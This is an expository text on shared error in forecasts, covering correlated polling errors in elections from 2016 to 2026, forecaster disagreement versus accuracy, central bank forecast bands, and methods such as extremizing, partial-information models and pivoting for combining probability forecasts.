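A large nonrandom sample can still give a more accurate average than a small random one. Meng compares a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to nonrandom administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the more accurate average unless their r is more than about 26 times the survey's.

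The formula also shows why a poll's error cannot be a fixed multiple of its margin. In the comments on the *Survey Statistics* post about the "total margin of error", a reader objected to the rule that the true error is twice the reported margin, because bias does not generally depend on sample size. Andrew Gelman, one of the four researchers behind the 2018 study, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary of their results but a poor general principle. For a huge online poll with a tiny reported margin, the doubled margin would still be far too small.

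### From a lead to a probability of winning

Predicting who will win requires knowing how polling errors in different states are related. Suppose a candidate leads the polls by 2 points in each of three states, and the error in each lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate loses a state if its polls overstate the lead by more than 2 points, or half a standard deviation. The probability of this is 31% in each state.

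If the three errors are independent, the chance of losing all three states is 0.31³, or about 3%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the chance is about 16%. The 16% figure comes from splitting each error into a national part and a local part, computing the chance of three losses for each possible value of the national part, and averaging over those values.

| Error correlation between states | Loses all three | Wins at least two | Wins all three |
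|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 77% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 70% | 53% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 69% |

Every row has the same 31% chance of losing any one state and the same expected number of wins. Correlation makes mixed results less likely and clean sweeps, whether wins or losses, more likely. It therefore raises the chance that a candidate who needs several upsets at once will get them, and a forecaster who ignores it will greatly underestimate that chance.

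The correlation of 0.75 is illustrative, and the true value probably varies by office and year. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of losing all three states would be about 11%, still more than three times the chance if the states were independent.

### The forecasts of 2016

Forecasts of the 2016 presidential election differed largely because they made different assumptions about shared polling error. The day before the vote, the New York Times put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85%. Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight put it at about 71%, the Huffington Post at 98%, and the Princeton Election Consortium, an academic poll aggregator, at more than 99%. Trump lost the popular vote but did about 2 points better than forecast, and he won Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

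All four forecasts had much the same polls to work from. One rough way to compare them is to treat the election as depending on a single 2-point lead and calculate the standard deviation of the error that each probability implies. A 71% chance implies a standard deviation of 3.6 points, 85% implies 1.9, 98% implies 1.0 and 99% implies 0.9. Averaging many polls can make the independent error that small, so the disagreement was mostly about the shared error.

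FiveThirtyEight's simulations moved states' results together, especially in states with similar populations. The Princeton model also had a term for an error common to all states, but Sam Wang, who ran the model, acknowledged after the election that he had made the term much too small. Tierney and Volfovsky attribute most of the overconfidence of poll-based forecasts in general to the false assumptions that polls are independent and that respondents are a random sample of voters.

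The confident forecasters could argue that one election cannot show which probability was right, since an event with a 2% chance does sometimes happen. This defence is strong when the forecasts being compared were fairly close together. Trump's victory was about twice as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under that of the New York Times, so it is only weak evidence that FiveThirtyEight's was better. If the favourite's true chance of winning were 71% in every election, it would take about 47 elections, or nearly 190 years, before the results would typically favour 71% over 85% by 20 to 1. The 50 states do not provide 50 separate tests, because their errors are related.

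The defence is much weaker for a forecast of 99%, since the result was 29 times as likely under a forecast of 71%. It also doesn't address the forecast's assumptions, which could have been tested before the election. In Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' data, which end in 2014, the average shared error of presidential polls in a state was 1.2 points of vote share. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points in the lead.

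Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in the average of ten polls of 800 people each in one state. If sampling noise were the only source of error, the lead would have a standard error of 1.1 points and the candidate would have a 96% chance of winning the state. Adding the historical shared error raises the standard deviation to 3.2 points and lowers the chance to 73%. Other states could raise the candidate's overall chance, but only to the extent that their polling errors differ from this state's.

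### Polling errors since 2016

Tierney and Volfovsky estimate that polls overstated the Democrats' share by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020. The available figure for 2024 measures error in the lead rather than in a party's share. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who says polls underestimated Trump by an average of about three points in 2016 and again in 2024.

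In the November 2026 midterms, the error changed sign. Polls gave the Democrats a lead of about 9 points in the national vote for the House of Representatives, and they won it by a little less than 14. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares polls with results in 27 races for senator and governor. The polls understated the Democrat's lead in 26 of them and overstated it in the other, the race for governor of Pennsylvania. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the other races, the probability of a split this lopsided would have been less than one in two million.

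The average understatement in Pew's list is 4.2 points, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 3.0 points around that average. The shift shared by all the races therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the mean squared error. Ten states had both kinds of race, and the correlation between their two errors is 0.66 once we subtract the averages. All of that correlation comes from Texas and Georgia, where polls of both races missed by 8 to 9 points, so it is weak evidence of an increase from the 0.45 in the older data.

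Whether 2026 was an unusually bad year for polls depends on which races and polls are included in the comparison. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, Rothschild (2026) used early counts of the national House vote and judged the error similar to 2020's and larger than those in 2016 and 2024. Morris (2026) also included individual races in his average and found a miss of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. The 2026 miss was the fourth largest in his data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

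Campbell, in *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief*, takes a milder view because the polls did point to large Democratic gains. But he notes that late polls in the Texas Senate race ranged from the Republican leading by 1 point to trailing by 7, and the Republican lost by more than 10. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reports that the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

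Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five firms in the six Senate races that a leading handicapper had rated as toss-ups. The firms' average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every poll that missed by more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat. Democrats won all six races. If these had been even contests with independent errors, the probability of either party winning all six would have been 3%. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, it would have been about 49%.

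### Correcting for the last error

If the shared error always favoured the same party, forecasters could subtract it. Morris (2026) tested this on past Senate polls by adjusting each year's averages for the bias of earlier elections. The adjusted averages were not reliably more accurate than the raw ones, and in many cases they were less accurate. An incorrect adjustment affects every race, so it adds to the shared error.

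Pollsters may have done something similar in 2026. After polls underestimated Trump in three presidential elections, many firms weighted their samples by party or by respondents' past votes to include enough Republicans. Rothschild cites a Pew finding that nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024. If fewer of Trump's voters turned out in 2026, a sample matched to the 2024 electorate would contain too many of them.

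Morris instead attributes most of the error to the models used to predict who would vote, especially those that relied heavily on past voting. He thinks the people in high-quality samples were politically representative. Both explanations involve a method that many firms shared. In mid-November, before the records of who had voted were available, Pew thought it was far too early to choose between causes.

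The Economist's forecasting model tried to predict the direction of polling error, which most models treat as inevitable but unpredictable. Rosenheck explains in the *Off the Charts* newsletter that the model first estimated which party would beat its national polls and by how much, then shifted every race accordingly. Its main evidence was that national polls for Congress usually exaggerate the leading party's advantage, with final margins averaging only half what the polls implied.

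This had worked well in 2022. In 2026 the model gave the Democrats a 52% chance of winning the Senate, while most competitors gave them 65% to 85%. The Democrats won the Senate with 56 of its 100 seats. In the House they were on course for 260 seats, one more than the top of the model's 95% interval.

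## Why agreement among forecasters does not reveal shared error

An error that all the forecasts share does not change the differences between them, so forecasts can agree closely and still be wrong. Before an election, a reader can see only how far the polls differ from one another, and may well take close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Pollsters learn how wrong they were within weeks, once officials have counted the votes.

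### What the spread measures

Take two forecasts of the same outcome and subtract one from the other. The outcome cancels, and so does any error that the two share. What remains is the difference between their separate errors. If both errors have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The sample variance of *n* forecasts, *s*², equals half the squared difference between two forecasts, averaged over all possible pairs. Its expected value is therefore

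E[*s*²] = σ²(1 − ρ)

Disagreement among forecasters estimates the variance of u_ij, the forecaster's own error. Averaging removes this error but leaves the error that forecasters share, which disagreement does not measure.

Panels with very different accuracy can therefore show the same spread. Suppose nine forecasts of inflation have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. They could come from good forecasters with unrelated errors (σ = 0.5, ρ = 0), and the error of their average would then have a standard deviation of 0.17 points. They could also come from poor forecasters who all rely on the same model (σ = 1.6, ρ = 0.9), and the error of their average would then have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The nine forecasts alone give no reason to prefer either explanation.

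Forecasters can also come to agree without their average becoming more accurate. If each member of a panel sees the others' figures and moves halfway towards the average, the spread and the usual standard error both halve, but the average and its error stay the same.

To get the variance of the average from the spread, replace σ² with *s*²/(1 − ρ) in the formula for equally correlated forecasts:

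Variance of the average = *s*²[ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/*n*]

The usual standard error includes only the 1/*n* term. The table shows the effect for nine forecasts with normal errors. The last column gives the coverage of the usual 95% interval, which here extends 2.31 standard errors either side of the average.

| Error correlation ρ | True standard deviation of the average's error | Ratio to the usual standard error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
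|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33*s* | 1.0 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.73*s* | 2.2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.05*s* | 3.2 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 1.56*s* | 4.7 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 3.02*s* | 9.1 | 19% |

At ρ = 0.5, the first term in the brackets equals 1, so even the average of an unlimited panel typically misses by as much as its members differ from the average. At ρ = 0.8, roughly the value Diebold, Mora and Shin estimated for forecasts of next quarter's growth, the average typically misses by twice that difference.

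An interval built from the spread is also very sensitive to ρ when ρ is high. Raising ρ from 0.7 to 0.9 nearly doubles the standard deviation in the table. If the analyst instead knew σ from past errors, the same change would raise the standard deviation by only 11%.

### Central banks' narrow bands

Magnus and Vasnev (2023), in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why central banks' forecasts are so often misleadingly precise. Their general result is that the estimated variance of a combination of three or more forecasts grows without limit as the correlation increases. The formula above does the same, because ρ/(1 − ρ) has no upper limit. If forecasters' errors are almost perfectly correlated, their forecasts should hardly differ, so even a small spread implies large errors.

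Two forecasts are enough for this result if their error variances are equal, but not if one forecaster is known to respond more strongly to shared shocks, because a single moderate shock could then explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. This may be why Magnus and Vasnev state the result for three or more.

When the theory was applied to forecasts by the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank, ignoring the correlation did harm in most cases, and credible bands required either a correlation estimated from past data or a fixed value above 0.7. An earlier version, *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* (2021), covered only the Bank of Japan and found the same threshold.

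The Bank of Japan's policy board has nine members, according to ING's *Bank of Japan won’t alter its policy normalisation path* (2026). Suppose their growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, which assumes independent errors, extends 0.15 points either side of the average. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the interval should extend 0.72 points, even though the spread among the forecasts is the same.

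A correlation of 0.7 is plausible for other panels too, since it lies between Diebold, Mora and Shin's estimates for American growth and inflation. But that figure comes from particular forecasts, and a panel whose members all start from the same staff analysis could easily have a higher correlation.

### A typical forecaster and the average

Economists sometimes treat disagreement as one component of uncertainty and add it to the variance of the shared error. Whether they should depends on whose error the interval describes. For any set of forecasts and any outcome, the following holds exactly:

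Average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of their average + disagreement

Disagreement here is the variance of the forecasts around their average, calculated by dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1. For the five harvest forecasts in the first section, it was 13.8 in both seasons. The analysts' average squared error was 14.0 in the good season, including 0.2 from the squared error of the average forecast. After the hailstorm it was 102.2, including 88.4 from the squared error of the average forecast. Disagreement therefore made up 99% of the total in the good season and 14% after the hailstorm.

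Lahiri and colleagues average this identity over many years. If lasting biases are negligible, a typical forecaster's squared error tends to the variance of the common shock plus the average variance of the forecasters' own errors, which is the source of disagreement. This total is σ² in the notation used here. In a large panel, the second variance adds almost nothing to the squared error of the average forecast.

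They recommend attaching the larger figure to a combined forecast. They argue that a policymaker who consults several experts faces the uncertainty of an expert picked at random from the panel, and that disagreement among the experts is itself a reason for doubt. They also point out that statisticians who average several models include the variance between the models. These arguments are reasonable if the policymaker might rely on any one of the experts. But a 95% interval centred on the average should contain 95% of outcomes, and the larger figure makes it too wide.

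Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, studied forecasts of quarterly inflation in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. For the current quarter, the mean squared error was 3.53 for individual forecasters and 1.17 for their average. For forecasts a year ahead, the errors were 7.50 and 3.55, respectively. If the width of an interval around the average were based on a typical individual's error, the interval would be about 1.7 times too wide for the current quarter and 1.5 times too wide a year ahead.

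Their figures also show that disagreement tracks the error of the average poorly. Subtracting the second figure from the first in each pair gives only a rough value for disagreement, because forecasters join and leave the survey. From forecasts for the current quarter to forecasts for a year ahead, the typical error of the average rose by about 74%, while the typical spread rose by about 29%.

Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, found that a common way of combining probability forecasts counts disagreement twice. Some surveys, including those of the European Central Bank and the Philadelphia Fed, ask each economist for a full probability distribution and publish the average of the distributions, known as a linear pool. The pool's variance is the average of the variances the economists stated, plus their disagreement. If the stated variances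 are right on average, they match the economists' own squared errors, which by the identity above already exceed the squared error of the average forecast by the amount of disagreement. Adding disagreement again makes the pool's variance too large by twice the disagreement.

Knüppel and Krüger illustrate this with two forecasters who each see one of two related pieces of information. When their forecasts are weighted equally, how much they disagree on a given occasion does not help predict how far their average will miss. Knüppel and Krüger therefore propose shifting every distribution to the panel's mean before averaging, so that disagreement does not add to the pool's variance. In their tests, this improved the pool's forecasts of inflation and stock returns. The pool is still too wide if the forecasters state their own uncertainty correctly, but they often do not.

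### Estimating shared error from a track record

Measuring shared error requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. Juodis and Kučinskas could estimate each forecaster's own noise without outcome data, by following the same people over many surveys and removing the movements their forecasts had in common. That method cannot show whether the common movements were correct.

Given past outcomes, an analyst can subtract each one from the average forecast for it. The mean of these errors estimates the constant bias, *m*. Their variance estimates the variance of c_j plus the average *s*² divided by *n*, a small remainder from the forecasters' own errors. An analyst who wants only an interval for the average can leave this remainder in, because those errors also affect the average.

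In the invented inflation panel from the first section, the eight yearly errors have a root mean square of 0.95 points. If 40 economists had answered each year, with a typical spread of 0.6 points, the usual standard error would have been 0.09 points, a tenth of the root mean square error.

The Federal Reserve uses past errors in a similar way. According to Lahiri and colleagues, members of its policy committee have stated since November 2007 whether their uncertainty is greater than, smaller than or similar to its typical past level. They take that level from a benchmark calculated from the errors of several private and government forecasters.

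A track record can also show whether some of the shared error was avoidable. Juodis and Kučinskas attribute 37.5% of the squared error of the average year-ahead forecast to bias, mainly because forecasters responded too weakly to news. They attribute the rest to events no one could have predicted. For forecasts of the current quarter, the share due to bias was only 10%.

### Counting separate episodes

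The invented panel made 320 forecasts in eight years, but these include only eight values of the shared error c_j, one for each year. Assuming normal errors with no constant bias, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of c_j runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 points. Adding another 40 economists would hardly narrow this interval, but 42 more years of independent errors would narrow it to roughly 20% either side of the estimate.

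Even the number of forecast dates can overstate the evidence, because errors at nearby dates are often correlated. If a survey asks every quarter about growth over the next four quarters, consecutive forecasts overlap by three quarters, and one recession can cause large errors in several surveys in a row. In Liu and Vasnev's airline example, successive monthly errors have a correlation of 0.54, so twelve months of data are equivalent to about seven independent months for estimating the size of the errors and about four for estimating a constant bias. The problem is worse for long-run forecasts. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) found that forecasters' errors about long-run inflation often go uncorrected for years.

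Careful studies therefore group all forecasts of the same event. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) compares economists' forecasts of US inflation with prices on Kalshi, a market where people bet on such figures. It looks at each inflation release at several points beforehand, so its 484 observations fall into only 79 groups. Its standard errors allow for correlation within each group.

The number of separate episodes in a dataset depends on which error is being studied. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' study covered 4,221 polls of 608 races, which is plenty for estimating how far the polls of a single race miss together. But the races took place in only nine election years, so the study contains nine observations of a shift that affects the whole country, and only four of those years had a presidential election.

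Recessions are just as scarce. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, used the American survey from 1982 to 2022, which roughly 30 to 50 economists answered each quarter for most of that time. The survey provides thousands of forecasts for that period, but only 41 years of outcomes and five recessions. Adding other countries would help less than their number suggests, because the recessions of 2008 and 2020 hit most of them at once.

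### Overconfident at long horizons, underconfident at short ones

Bassetti and colleagues show why it would be a mistake to widen all intervals by the same factor, even if intervals usually leave out shared error.

The survey asks economists how likely growth or inflation is to fall within each of several ranges. Bassetti and colleagues fitted a distribution to each economist's answers and took its variance as the economist's stated uncertainty. They then divided the squared forecast error by that variance. If economists judge their own uncertainty correctly, the ratio should average 1.

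Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarises the results in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). Between one and two years ahead, the ratio of actual to stated error variance averaged two to four for both growth and inflation, so the forecasters' stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 2. If the errors were normal, their 95% intervals would cover 67% to 83% of outcomes. At horizons shorter than four quarters, the ratio fell below 1, so the forecasters had overstated their uncertainty.

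The evidence for overconfidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of forecasts. Bassetti and colleagues used standard errors that allow for shocks shared across forecasters and over time, and these standard errors were large. For growth, the ratio was clearly above 1 only at horizons of more than six quarters. For inflation, the 90% intervals included 1 at every horizon.

Even so, doubling every interval would make the short-range ones far too wide. It would also leave a second problem at long horizons. Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) found no sign that economists forecasting growth more than five quarters ahead missed by more when they said they were less certain. For horizons of three quarters or less, the results were consistent with errors rising in proportion to stated uncertainty.

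Del Negro concludes that forecasters judge current economic uncertainty well but cannot predict how it will change. Multiplying their long-range intervals by a constant therefore cannot make those intervals contain the outcome equally often in calm years and in crises.

These ratios describe individual economists, and the average forecast needs a different correction. Suppose the average forecast has half the squared error of a typical member, which is close to what Juodis and Kučinskas found for inflation a year ahead. The members' average stated variance is then right for the average forecast if they understate their own variances by a factor of two, and half what it should be if they understate them by a factor of four. At short horizons, where members overstate their own uncertainty, their average stated variance is much too large. A user can find the right width only from the average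 forecast's past errors, measured separately at each horizon.

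## When an average of probabilities is too cautious and when it is too confident

An interval that ignores shared error is too narrow, and so overconfident. An average of probabilities can instead be too cautious, lying too close to 50%, because each forecaster may have evidence that the others lack. How far to move the average away from 50%, if at all, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

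### Three forecasts of 75%

Suppose three analysts forecast whether a company will default on a loan. Each starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, reads one report on the company's finances, and raises the probability to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the company will default than if it won't. Each analyst's evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.

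In each of the following cases, three analysts start from even odds and each arrive at a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If they read three separate reports with unrelated errors, the combined odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If all three read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is 75%. If that report is misleading, even 75% is too high. For instance, if reports of its kind are right only 60% of the time when the analysts believe they are right 75% of the time, the right answer is 60%.

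Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. One coin is chosen at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The combined probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Any correct rule for combining the two forecasts therefore needs an assumption about what the forecasters saw.

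The analysts' record on other questions can help show whether they relied on separate reports or a shared one. Suppose they assess 1,000 companies, half of which default, and each analyst says 75% or 25% and leans the right way three times in four. If they use separate reports, all three will lean the same way on about 438 companies and be right on about 422 of those. If they share a report, they will agree on all 1,000 and be right on 750. Agreement between analysts is therefore stronger evidence if they have often disagreed on other questions.

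### Extremizing

Extremizing moves an averaged probability away from 50% to allow for information that forecasters hold separately. The usual formula turns an average probability p into

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a:

log[t / (1 − t)] = a × log[p / (1 − p)]

Raising the odds of an average forecast to a power a greater than 1 moves the probability away from 50%. With a = 1, the probability stays the same. With a = 3, a forecast of 75% becomes 96%, which is the right answer for three analysts with separate reports. With a = 2.5, 60% becomes 73% and 90% becomes 99.6%.

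*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a should often exceed 1. The first reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Suppose the best possible forecast is 90%, and three people perceive it with errors of +2, 0 and −2 in log-odds. They report 98.5%, 90% and 55%, which have a mean of 81%. The median is still 90%, and averaging the log-odds and converting back also gives 90%.

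The second reason also affects the median. Forecasters know that they lack some of the relevant information, so they report probabilities closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests, which can make their individual forecasts more accurate. In the model, each forecaster multiplies the log-odds suggested by their evidence by a number c below 1, and setting a = 1/c undoes this. Someone whose evidence suggests 90% but who halves the log-odds will report 75%, and a = 2 restores the 90%. The group has more information than any member, so its forecast can be further from 50%.

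Baron and colleagues illustrated both effects with data from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,973 people answered questions about international events. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they found the value of a that gave the lowest Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

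| Forecasters | Method | Best a | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

As the theory predicts, the median needed less extremizing than the mean, and the more expert group needed less than the other. Extremizing cut the Brier score of the mean by 21% for the more expert group and 29% for the less expert group. After extremizing, the less expert group had the better score.

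These improvements are probably somewhat too large, because Baron and colleagues chose each a using the same questions on which they scored it. The values of a are also less certain than they look. The paper's error figures, 0.03 to 0.09, show how much a varied when one question at a time was left out, and leaving out one question in 80 can never change a much. The standard conversion multiplies such figures by about nine, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.45 for the experts' mean and 0.8 for the non-experts', so the two values could easily be equal.

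In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) extremized the average of the log-odds. Their method beat several widely used alternatives on 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 experts.

A few dozen questions can still give a misleading impression of whether extremizing helps. If 90% is exactly right for every question, raising it to 95% improves the Brier score nine times out of ten, but makes it so much worse the tenth time that the average score gets worse in the long run. On 20 independent questions, however, there is a 39% chance that at most one of the events fails to happen, and in that case the extremized forecasts score better.

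Extremizing does the most harm when forecasters rely on the same evidence. The four forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 described earlier averaged about 88%, which becomes 99.4% with a = 2.5. All four drew on much the same polls, so extremizing their average would have counted the same evidence several times. Baron and colleagues also report cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because people's judgments were already much too extreme.

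The formula can even move a forecast the wrong way. It pushes probabilities away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that it should push them away from the prior, the probability forecasters would give before seeing any particular evidence. Suppose 10% of companies default, and three analysts with separate reports each say 25%. Each report has tripled the odds of default from 1:9 to 1:3. Together the reports multiply the starting odds by 27, to 3:1, so the right answer is 75%. The usual formula with a = 2.5 instead lowers the 25% to 6%.

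### Forecasters with overlapping information

Ordinary averaging makes sense if all forecasters are estimating the same true probability and make independent errors. The partial information framework instead assumes that their forecasts differ because they hold or use different but overlapping parts of the available information. It also assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

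These two assumptions are enough to show why averages tend to be too cautious. Let X be one forecaster's probability and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance of X and Y across questions equals the variance of X. The covariance of the panel's average with Y is therefore the average of the members' variances. Since every calibrated forecaster has the same long-run mean, this equals the variance of the panel's average, V, plus the long-run average disagreement, D. Dividing by V gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts outcomes from the panel's average:

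Slope = 1 + D/V

If the members ever disagree, the slope is above 1, and the average should move further from the base rate. For the three analysts with separate reports, D and V are both 0.031, so the slope is 2 and their average typically moves only half as far from 50% as it should. With a shared report, D is zero and the average needs no correction. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally that a weighted average is never the best possible way to combine differing forecasts, whether they are probabilities or quantities.

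Disagreement still does not reveal shared error, as the previous section explained. This result uses disagreement to estimate how much separate information a panel has, and it assumes that the analysts are calibrated, which rules out shared error. If all the analysts trust a misleading report, they are not calibrated, and no one can tell this from their forecasts alone.

To obtain a practical formula, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar treat an event as the result of many small pieces of information, some positive and some negative. The event happens if their sum is positive, which has a starting probability of 50%. Each of n forecasters knows the sum of a fraction δ of the pieces, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their pieces in common. The best combination converts each probability to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve (0.67 for 75%), averages these numbers,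 multiplies the average by

k√(1 − δ) / √(1 − kδ), where k = n / [1 + (n − 1)λ]

and converts the result back to a probability. The quantity k has the same form as the effective number of forecasts, with overlap in place of error correlation.

If three forecasters say 75% and each knows a fifth of the pieces, the combined probability is 75% with complete overlap, 86% with half overlap and 99.8% with none. The last figure is higher than the 96% in the first example because the analysts' reports there were only clues to the outcome, while the pieces in this model together decide it, and three separate fifths make up 60% of them. With half overlap, the combined probability rises from 86% to 92% if each forecaster knows half of the pieces instead of a fifth.

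The model can estimate δ and λ without any outcomes, because better-informed forecasts lie further from 50% and forecasters with similar information give similar answers. Satopää and colleagues applied it to 123 events forecast by 44 "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's first year. It achieved a better Brier score than averages of the probabilities or log-odds. Satopää and colleagues also observe that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. Team members know a lot and share it, so each forecast already contains most of what the team knows.

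A more general version of the model drops the assumption that all forecasters have the same amount of information and share it to the same degree. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää and colleagues tested it on the 100 most active forecasters in the project's second year. Compared with averaged log-odds, its typical error was about 2% lower three to four months before a question was due to close, 17% lower at two to three months, and 21% lower at one to two months. The simple averages stopped getting more accurate after about 30 forecasters, while the model was still improving at 65, the largest group tested.

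The comparison included only plain means and medians, because the usual way of extremizing requires past outcomes to choose the parameter a. The results therefore do not show that modelling the overlap is better than extremizing with a well-chosen a.

The model also estimated that superforecasters knew on average 80% of the relevant information, compared with 47% for people working alone and 50% for members of ordinary teams. But it infers how much people know from how widely their forecasts vary across questions, so someone who makes bold forecasts at random would look well informed.

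### Bias, information and noise

Separating knowledge from random boldness requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) developed the BIN model for this purpose and used it to study why some groups in the Good Judgment Project forecast better than others.

Their illustration is a forecast of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without further information, the right forecast is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, so the variation in these forecasts reflects information. A forecaster who is mistakenly given the result of an unrelated toss will also say 0% half the time and 50% half the time, but only because of noise. One who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%, which is bias. The average Brier scores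 would be 0.125 with the useful information, 0.188 for always saying 25%, 0.200 with the bias and 0.250 with the noise.

The BIN model represents each event by a hidden variable with a variance of 1, and the event happens if the variable is positive. A forecaster forms an imperfect reading of this variable. Bias is the mean of the reading minus the mean of the variable. Information is the covariance between the two, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Noise is the variance of the reading minus that covariance. The model assumes that forecasters do not notice their own bias and noise, because if they did, they would correct for both, and neither could be detected from the forecasts.

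To compare two groups, Satopää and colleagues estimated all three quantities for each group and calculated how much each difference contributed to the gap in Brier scores. The contributions depend on the order in which the calculation changes the quantities, so the researchers averaged them over all six orders. The data were forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, with "yes" always meaning a change from the status quo.

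They examined training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams, and the selection of the top 2% of forecasters as superforecasters. Lower noise was the main source of improvement in all three. This was true even of the training, which warned people about common biases but left estimated bias almost unchanged, at 0.45 for trained individuals and 0.46 for untrained ones. Superforecasters' advantage therefore came largely from forecasts that varied less for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Letting the groups differ in information hardly improved the model's fit, which is a reason to be cautious about the large differences in knowledge that the earlier model found.

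The superforecasters were selected, not randomly assigned, and they also worked together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the noise reduction came from the people and how much from their teamwork. The model also treats events as independent. In support of this assumption, Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between forecasts of different events. But that check would not reveal a war or financial crisis that changed several outcomes at once, because it compares forecasts rather than outcomes.

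Noise in the BIN model includes anything that moves a forecast without being related to the outcome, so it is broader than sampling noise. If every forecaster has read the same false rumour, the noise it causes is a shared error and makes the average too confident. A panel whose members share much of their noise needs less extremizing than their separate knowledge would suggest, and may need none. The same concern applies to pooled forecasts by language models, which the next section covers.

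### Asking forecasters about one another

Another way to find out how much information people share is to ask each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. Palley and Soll introduced this method, called pivoting, in 2019. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) describes how comparing the estimates with the predictions can correct an average that gives too much weight to shared information.

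In an invented example, a large crowd estimates how many people attended a festival. Everyone has seen a newspaper's figure of 100 thousand, but the true number is 200 thousand. Some people also have private information, such as a count from one gate. They sensibly give the newspaper some weight because their own evidence is weak. But since they all do this, the newspaper's error stays in the average however many people answer. The errors in their private information cancel out across the crowd, so the best combined estimate would give the newspaper almost no weight.

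The predictions of others' answers lie even closer to the newspaper's figure. People with private information expect that others have seen the newspaper but cannot assume that others have evidence like their own. If f is the average estimate and g the average prediction of others' estimates, the gap f − g indicates the direction in which private information is pulling the crowd. The two main versions of the method are

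Minimal pivot = f + (f − g) = 2f − g

Neutral pivot = f + 2(f − g) = 3f − 2g

The ideal correction would multiply the gap by 1/(pw), where p is the share of people with private information and w is the weight they give it. Nobody running the survey knows p or w. The table shows the results for the festival, in thousands, at three values of pw.

| pw | Average estimate f | Average prediction g | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
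|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 125 | 106 | 144 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 125 | 175 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 164 | 196 | 212 |

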